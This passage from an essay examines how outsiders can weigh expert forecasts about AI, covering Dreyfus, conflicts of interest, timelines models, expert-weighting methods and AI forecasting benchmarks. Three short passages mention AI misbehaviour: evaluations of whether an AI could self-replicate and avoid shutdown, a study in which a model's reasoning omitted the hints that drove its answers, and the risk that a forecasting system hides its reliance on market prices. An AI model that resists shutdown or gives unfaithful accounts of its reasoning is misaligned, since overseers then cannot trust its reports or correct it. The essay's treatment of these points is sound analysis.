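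Dreyfus attributed these difficulties to three things that people do and that he thought digital computers could not. A chess player notices a promising part of the board before calculating any moves, because the rest of the position affects what stands out. People can also tell the essential parts of a problem from the incidental ones, and can leave a word's meaning partly open until the context settles it. He thought a program had to spell everything out in separate, unambiguous steps. He used this account to predict what digital computers would be able to do.

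| Kind of activity | Examples | Dreyfus's forecast for digital computers | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation | Possible | Already achieved by 1965 |
| Simple formal systems | Checkers, basic logic | Possible | Achieved |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go | Possible only to a small extent | Computers beat a world chess champion in 1997 and a leading Go player in 2016 |
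| Everyday activity without fixed rules | Understanding language, solving riddles | Impossible | Language models do both |

For decades, Dreyfus's predictions held up much better than the Dartmouth group's. Optimism faded, good chess programs took much longer than Simon had predicted, and ambiguity in language proved as troublesome as Dreyfus had said. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that he was often right for the right reasons. A listener who simply trusted the people with better credentials would have been badly wrong about what to expect for most of their life.

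But Dreyfus was also wrong about the limits of digital computers. He wrote that "the boundary is near" and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". He said that nobody could then do anything directly towards building intelligent machines, and that such machines would eventually need hardware that was not digital. The programs that now translate, write and prove theorems run on digital computers. His defenders can fairly say that these programs are closer to his picture of human thought, because they learn from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote out. That supports his psychology, but his prediction about machines failed. The better-qualified side was nearer the truth about whether computers could ever do such things.

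The reply from AI researchers illustrates how little a listener can conclude from who argues better. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an internal MIT memo, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of getting nearly all his facts wrong, relying on old articles, and inferring from the failure of one method that no method could work. He also pointed out that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press. Papert asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where existing ones failed. Dreyfus had ignored this possibility, and it was the one that eventually proved him wrong.

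Goldman's indirect signs clearly favored Papert over Dreyfus. But Papert said he was attacking Dreyfus's reasoning, not his conclusions, so even a complete victory would not have refuted the forecast of slow progress. Papert denied that the field was stagnating, but it took nearly thirty more years for a computer to beat the world chess champion.

An outsider in 1965 had better evidence than either side's qualifications. Dreyfus had collected short-range forecasts that had already failed, including forecasts that a device would read whole printed pages by about 1959 and that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. He also quoted insiders who shared his doubts. Anthony Oettinger, who had produced the first mechanical dictionary, called the outlook for high-quality automatic translation "grim". Even Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organisers, had come to think that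 translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer.

One dispute can't show how often credentials mislead, and people remember this one because the outsider did well. Armstrong and colleagues think outsiders who contradict a field are usually wrong. The Dartmouth group's credentials were good evidence that they knew how to build and program computers, but much weaker evidence that they could predict how long an unprecedented project would take.

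### Interests

Goldman thinks a novice who has nothing else to go on should prefer an expert with no reason to mislead. He cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may mainly fund research on drugs that already look promising, so bias may not explain the whole difference. But a favourable conclusion is less informative when it comes from a group that rarely reaches an unfavourable one.

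Conflicts of interest are a particular problem with AI because the people who know most about unreleased models also gain most from what the public believes about them. AI company leaders' short-term forecasts have been more accurate than most other groups', so ignoring them would be a mistake. It is also hard to tell in which direction their interests bias their forecasts.

Google DeepMind, for example, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, had been a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's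 *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. AI might contribute a great deal to progress that stays at a steady pace, if other sources of progress are running out. Google also released new models between the two statements. But a company can gain from either message, since a lab that is not speeding up worries regulators less and one whose AI improves itself impresses customers and investors. An outsider therefore can't correct for the bias just by assuming that the company always exaggerates. The 88% is more useful than either summary because it is a specific figure that an auditor could check.

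Critics of the AI companies have interests too. Bengio founded a nonprofit in 2025 to develop safer AI, and its funding depends partly on concern about the danger. LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds an alternative to language models, so he benefits if people believe language models are a dead end. Hinton removed one source of bias when he left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the risks. His warnings also cast doubt on the value of his life's work, which makes self-interest a less likely explanation for them, though they brought him a lot of attention.

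### Who chooses to study AI risk

A field can also be biased even when nobody in it has anything to gain. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying that possibility. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 capable researchers think the danger is serious. If 30% of those 100 go into the field and only 1% of the other 900 do, the field will have 30 worried researchers and 9 unworried ones. About 77% of its specialists will then think the danger is serious, compared with 10% of the original group, even though nobody has learned anything new.

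The same thing happens in reverse at AI companies, since people who think the technology is too dangerous to build are less likely to take jobs building it. Self-selection may also help explain why company researchers are more likely than academics to expect explosive growth. The companies may attract people who already expect it, and their staff also see newer models.

Most specialists in AI risk are worried about it, but part of that agreement existed before they entered the field, because people who already worry about a risk are more likely to study it. This selection doesn't show that they are wrong. People who become epidemiologists presumably worry about epidemics more than most, and they are still the right people to ask about them. Study can also change minds, and the views of researchers who changed theirs after entering a field are better evidence, especially if they can point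 to what persuaded them.

In October 2026 Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urges safety-minded staff to resign from the companies building the most advanced models. If many did, the views of the remaining staff would become harder to interpret. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers think the danger is serious and 20 of those leave. The worried share falls from 30% to 12.5% without any new evidence about the danger. Those who left could speak more freely, as Jacob Coxon did after resigning from Anthropic, but their knowledge of the newest models would gradually go out of date. Outsiders would increasingly have to choose between current staff who are comfortable with the work and former staff who are worried but less informed.

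### Track records that a novice can check

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. A novice who can't judge an expert's answer at first may be able to judge it later. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone keeps making such predictions correctly, a novice can conclude that the person has special knowledge, even if the novice doesn't understand it.

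Goldman adds that many questions put to experts have a huge number of possible answers. A doctor who picks the right medicine from tens of thousands is very unlikely to have guessed, whereas guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right. A forecaster who correctly predicted a future AI model's score, cost and date would therefore deserve more credit than one who correctly predicted only that progress would be fast.

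Goldman thinks a novice may also infer that people whom a proven expert has trained or vouched for have similar skill. But this doesn't help with the disagreement among Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. All three backed neural networks for decades while most of their field doubted the approach, so the same success counts in favour of each. LeCun also worked under Hinton as a young researcher, so Hinton's record lends him support too. Their record is a good reason to listen to any of them about what neural networks can learn, but it can't show which of them is right about extinction.

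### When only experts can recognise experts

In some fields a novice may never see the kind of result that made the eclipse predictions checkable. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a cognitive island if people already need expertise in it to recognise its experts. It must meet two conditions:

1. No test of expertise in the field gives a result that outsiders can understand.
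2. The field is not linked to another field that has such a test.

Car repair fails the first condition, since anyone can tell whether the car starts. Particle physics may meet the first condition but fails the second, because nuclear engineers rely on it and outsiders can see that reactors work. Nguyen thinks the most likely cognitive islands are morality and the appreciation of art. Someone with no moral sense couldn't recognise good moral advice, and no other field's success depends on moral expertise.

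Outsiders can check forecasts of what AI models will do next year against the results. Anyone can see whether a program runs, and a computer can check whether a proof is valid. Forecasts of extinction, or of the date of human-level AI (machines that match people at every kind of mental work), are much harder to check, because there has been no result to look at and success in AI engineering does little to test them. A reactor would fail if the physics behind it were badly wrong, but a language model works equally well whether its builders are right or wrong about extinction.

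Still, outsiders have some ways to check these forecasts. They can see some of the steps towards human-level AI, and should eventually be able to see when it arrives. Nguyen calls fields where tests exist but are obscure or slow "cognitive swamps". He suggests that high-end finance was one before the mortgage crash, because outsiders found it so hard to check. Forecasting the date of human-level AI fits that description well. Forecasting extinction is nearer to a true island, because nobody would be left to learn from the only decisive test.

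The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that expert advice on morality is useless, because anyone able to recognise a moral expert doesn't need the advice. Nguyen replies that only complete novices face this problem. Most people who want advice already know something. If a friend reaches the same conclusions faster, or keeps raising considerations that they come to see as important, they can reasonably decide that the friend knows more. Someone who has learned the basics of how AI models are trained could choose advisers on AI risk in the same way.

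This method works only if the listener starts out roughly right. Suppose one expert says that AI is very dangerous and another says it isn't. Two listeners give each expert a 50% chance of being reliable. They assume that a reliable expert is right 90% of the time and an unreliable one half the time. The listeners differ only in that one starts out 70% sure that AI is very dangerous and the other 30% sure.

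By Bayes' rule, the experts' contradictory statements cancel out, so each listener keeps their original view of the danger but changes their view of the experts. The more worried listener still gives the expert who warns of danger a 50% chance of being reliable, but lowers the other expert to 31%. The less worried listener does the opposite. When the experts next disagree, each listener will lean towards the one who shared their original opinion. Nguyen calls the eventual result a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

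Opponents who trust different experts will also find it hard to settle a dispute by appointing experts. If legislators who fear AI trust Hinton and other legislators trust LeCun, neither group will accept the other's choice. Nguyen considers the radical remedy of listening to everyone equally instead of selecting experts. In the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner's computer simulations, this helped people find the truth only if more confident people were also more often right. Experts who predict the long-term future of AI have had little opportunity to develop confidence that matches their accuracy.

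## Ways to rely less on unexplained judgement

An outsider who can't tell which expert to trust can look for methods that require less trust. The oldest is to replace the expert with a formula. Anyone who applies the same formula to the same data gets the same answer.

In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of health and human behaviour that compared formulas with professionals such as doctors and psychologists, on tasks such as making diagnoses and predicting success in training. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the professionals in 6% to 16%, depending on how Grove's team analysed the data. In the rest they did about equally well. Experienced professionals did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones, and professionals did worse against them when the evidence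 included an interview.

On the strictest count, the professionals predicted better than the formulas in only eight of the 136 comparisons. Grove and Paul Meehl had suggested in 1996 that chance explained some of these results, and that the professionals often had information the formula lacked. Meehl's example was a formula that gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned in 1989 that professionals who are free to overrule a formula find too many such exceptions.

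The nearest thing to a formula in AI forecasting is trend extrapolation, which individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat. Someone still has to choose the trend and decide whether a surprising new model is a reason to depart from it or an ordinary fluctuation. The formulas in Grove's review were also derived from many past cases with known outcomes, which forecasters of human-level AI don't have.

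### Biological anchors

Without past cases, an expert can still write down a model and let other people change its inputs. Ajeya Cotra did this in 2020 in a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors". It forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra tried to estimate what earlier forecasters had simply asserted, which was how much computing power such AI would need. The calculation had four steps:

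1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020.
2. Estimate how fast better methods reduce that number.
3. Estimate how fast computing gets cheaper and how much companies will spend on it.
4. For each year, work out the probability that the largest affordable training run is big enough.

Cotra based step 1 on six comparisons with biology. The lowest started from the computation a human brain does while growing up, which is 10²⁴ operations (about 10¹⁵ per second for about 10⁹ seconds). The highest, about 10⁴¹ operations, was for the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. Three others used the size of the brain to guess the size of the AI model, and one used the size of the human genome.

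These estimates differ by a factor of up to 10¹⁷, so the answer depends heavily on how they are weighted. Cotra gave 5% to the estimate based on the brain's lifetime, 65% to the three based on brain size, 10% to the one based on the genome and 10% to the one based on evolution, and left 10% for the possibility that none of them was enough. The price of computing is measured, but the weights were Cotra's judgement. The result was an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

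Step 2 mattered a lot. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computing required every two to three years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement 16-fold, while halving every eight months cuts it about 33,000-fold. The faster rate may not hold for every kind of AI or for a whole decade, but anyone who prefers it can put it into the model and see how the forecast changes. In 2022, Cotra moved the median forecast to about 2040. Critics could not have identified which assumption to correct if Cotra had announced only the year 2050.

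### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario informed by "trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI, and previous forecasting successes". The last two are reasons to trust the authors. They later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI that matches top experts, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

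A separate timelines model supported the scenario. One version extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, until AI could replace a company's best programmers. The modellers had to guess what time horizon that would require. They also had to guess whether each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the one before, and they gave considerable weight to a curve on which each takes 10% less.

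In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, aimed largely at that curve. If the first doubling takes T months, the time needed for n doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total never exceeds 10T, however large n becomes. If T is five months, the time horizon becomes infinite within 50 months, whatever its starting value. Suppose AI can do 15-minute tasks and must reach tasks of one working month, about 167 hours. On this curve that takes about 31 months. If AI could do only 15-second tasks, a sixtieth as long, it would take about 40 months. With steady doublings, the lower starting point would add about 30 months instead of nine. Much of the result therefore came from the choice of curve, though readers might have attributed it to METR's data, and titotal argued that the data did not support that curve.

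Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected errors, but defended the curve. He argued that an AI that can do tasks of any length as well as people has an infinite time horizon, so growth must at some point become faster than steady doubling. That is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts or that 10% is the right figure. The group had also shared a graph with an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that by the end of 2025 the time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the actual model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the path on the graph.

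By August 2026 the group had conceded that disagreement over the curve could produce "vastly different predictions". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced a method that depends less on the curve. The method forecasts the arrival of the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version needs three inputs, shown here with Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates.

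| Input | Estimate | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up coding now | 2 times | A METR study (1.04 to 1.2 times), a survey of Anthropic's staff (4 times) and another researcher's private estimate |
| Time for the gain (the speed-up minus 1) to double | 5 months | Staff surveys suggested about 3.5 months, but two researchers Kokotajlo respects thought it was longer |
| Speed-up when the Automated Coder arrives | 20 times | The full model's figure of 32, lowered by judgement |

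The waiting time is

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. Starting from METR's 1.2 instead of 2 makes it 33 months, and starting from the staff survey's 4 makes it 13. The model makes it easy to see how much this matters, but it can't decide which figure is right. The second input is also partly deference to other experts, so expert authority has moved inside the calculation.

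Three methods, based on coding speed-ups, time horizons and company revenue, gave Kokotajlo similar dates. Their agreement would be more reassuring if different people had chosen the inputs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Their final forecasts differed widely even though they shared a model. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

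Part of the difference came from adjustments made after running the model. Lifland had also overruled the 2025 model, choosing 2030 for a similar milestone instead of the model's December 2028. Impressions can also affect a model's inputs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon needed for the Automated Coder from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At his doubling time of four months, that cut brings the date forward by about six months. Opus 4.6 may have been a good reason to change the estimate, but readers have only Kokotajlo's word for how much it should count.

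### How accurate the scenario was

In August the authors estimated that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This is a good result for a forecast with so many specific figures, and much better than most forecasters managed over the same period. But the percentage depends on judgement. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025, they got a pace of about 58% to 66% by averaging by category. Weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. They preferred the lower figures because they thought computing power should count for less.

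The August grading left out some older predictions. Its worst result was for AI's prominence in public opinion, which had barely changed in the survey the forecasters had chosen. AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but if forecasters change the measure after seeing the result, readers again have to trust their judgement.

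METR then estimated a speed-up at Anthropic so large that it was very unlikely under the model. In response, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure. In those, the median date for an AI that could replace the best human researchers was February 2027. The date was later when they also required a match with a much smaller speed-up in May, because this implied slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All of these are explicit calculations, but the first uses METR's own judgement about redacted evidence.

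### Weighting experts by a test

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a different remedy, which he set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). It keeps the experts' judgement but gives more weight to experts who pass a test. The test uses questions whose answers the organiser knows, or will soon know, but the expert does not. For each quantity, the expert gives three values that have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being too high. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

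Cooke computes two scores. Calibration is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. With N questions it is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in bin i and pᵢ is the share that should have. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. It is zero for an expert whose ranges are no narrower than the whole span of plausible values, and halving every range adds roughly 0.6. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff, here 0.05.

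Suppose three AI researchers answer ten test questions.

| Researcher | True values in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 46% |
| Ben | 0, 3, 6, 1 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 54% |
| Carla | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0% |

Carla sounds the most precise, but six of the ten answers fell outside her 90% ranges. Ben gets slightly more weight than Ana because his ranges were narrower and still reasonably well calibrated. Suppose they forecast whether AI will pass some new test within a year, and Ana says 20%, Ben 50% and Carla 95%. A simple average gives 55%, while Cooke's weights give 36%.

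The evidence for the method is fairly good. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33. An earlier check by the decision analyst Robert Clemen found a much less convincing advantage. These comparisons also relied on test questions, not the questions decision-makers wanted answered.

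The organiser still has to use judgement in choosing the test. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so a test based on next month's scores, though convenient, could eliminate a good forecaster because of one surprising release. A better test would cover a mix of subjects, such as the cost of a training run, how long companies take to adopt a new tool, how often AI-written code needs repair, how many chips a factory ships, and how soon a regulator acts after an accident. Unpublished survey results and completed but unreleased evaluations would work well, because the answers already exist but forecasters can't look them up.

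Such a test could help weight forecasts of AI's use in ordinary work over the next two years, but not forecasts of extinction, because nobody knows whether skill at the test questions would carry over to predicting extinction.

### Making opponents find their disagreement

Experts can find out why they disagree even when nobody can test them on the question that matters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an attempt to do this with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger. The worried participants were specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over several weeks in 2023, they read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

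Neither side moved much. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The odds implied by the final estimates still differ by a factor of about 200, so to reach the worried group's view, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if such a catastrophe is going to happen as if it isn't.

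The best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found would settle little. One of the strongest asked whether evaluators such as METR would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer should narrow the gap by about one percentage point out of twenty.

Participants came to understand each other's arguments and still disagreed, so misunderstanding did not explain the dispute. They had fairly similar expectations for the next few years but differed about what would happen after that and about where the burden of proof lay. Sceptics thought that drastic claims need strong evidence and that change usually comes slowly enough for people to respond. The worried group thought that creating something more capable than people is dangerous unless someone shows otherwise. The groups were much closer on the wider question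 of whether AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the worried group 40%.

Much of the gap between an expert who says 20% and one who says 0.12% comes from starting assumptions, on which technical expertise gives little authority. A listener can therefore stop asking which of them knows more about next year's models. But 22 people are a small sample, the organisers chose them because they disagreed, and people who had argued in public might have been reluctant to change their estimates.

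### AI forecasters

The newest approach is to use forecasts made by AI systems. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems' forecasts of real events and compares them with those of superforecasters. A program generates half of the questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

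Superforecasters were still ahead of AI in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated the trend and projected that AI would match them in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. Some systems were reported to have matched them earlier, including one in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) whose results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such results, cautioned against treating them as proof of equality and called for live tests. One comparison in the review used questions that had already resolved, so the answers could have leaked into the material the system read.

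*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. A test comparing their overall accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, which means the data showed no clear difference but did not establish that the two were equal. The institute thought the results fitted parity better than an AI lead. Parity came sooner than most people had expected. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028 and the median expert by 2030.

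Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in their reputation, but its objections are specific. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term and rich in data. The superforecasters also answered only once, in 2024, under time pressure and without working in teams. The AI systems of 2026 faced different questions, so comparing them with the superforecasters requires a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

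The other objection is that forecasters can copy the market on market questions, because they see its recent price, which is itself a good forecast. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It also describes a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market, and the system's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices.

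In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by submitting the displayed price unchanged. The benchmark converts the average Brier penalty B into an index of (1 − √B) × 100, so answering 50% every time scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Copying the price would score 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. The benchmark's own simple AI forecasters scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying it.

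Copying explains most of what ordinary systems achieve but probably not the top results, though the evidence for that exception is thin. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters each looked better than the price when tested alone. Other people had singled out these two beforehand, so luck in a long search is less likely to explain their results. The superforecasters had also seen the price, so it gave the machines no special advantage.

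Live tournaments avoid the old human baseline. In Metaculus' contests, a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best AI systems, and the systems can't see the professionals' answers. The score for each yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(AI team's probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the AI team's average score against the professionals as −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) gives it as −0.26. If the professionals gave 60% to an outcome that then happened, the AI team would score −20 by giving it 49% and −0.26 by giving it 59.8%. The summer difference could easily be due to chance, but four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

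De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in Metaculus' open summer contest. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. By late 2026 they could, on the usual kinds of short-term questions.

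### Whether the authority has only moved

An AI system with a record of accurate forecasts deserves the same kind of trust as a weather forecaster, even from people who don't understand its reasons. It is also easier to test than a person. If someone finds enough unrelated events, it can answer 80,000 questions to show that its smallest probabilities aren't exaggerated, which no person could do. Anyone can also check whether its answer stays the same when a question is worded ten different ways.

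De Neufville argues that people often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and that AI can do the analysis instead. For example, one system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. If De Neufville is right, forecasts should depend less on unexplained judgement. But the process that produces the final number is still hard to inspect. Cassi's system combines several models' forecasts and has another model review their reasoning before it answers, so the result doesn't come from a single written argument. Other leading systems are also hard to inspect because they are proprietary.

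A model's written reasons may also leave out what determined its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and found that when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but a forecasting system could similarly follow a market price and then write a persuasive analysis that never refers to it. With a machine, though, an investigator can check for this by removing the price and running the forecast again.

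The forecasting record is weakest on the questions where people most want to use it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that about a year earlier, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. Nobody knows how far they have caught up. Governments would need to answer such questions to decide whether restricting AI would make it safer. Alexander adds that the best human and AI forecasters have kept underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it did so in September.
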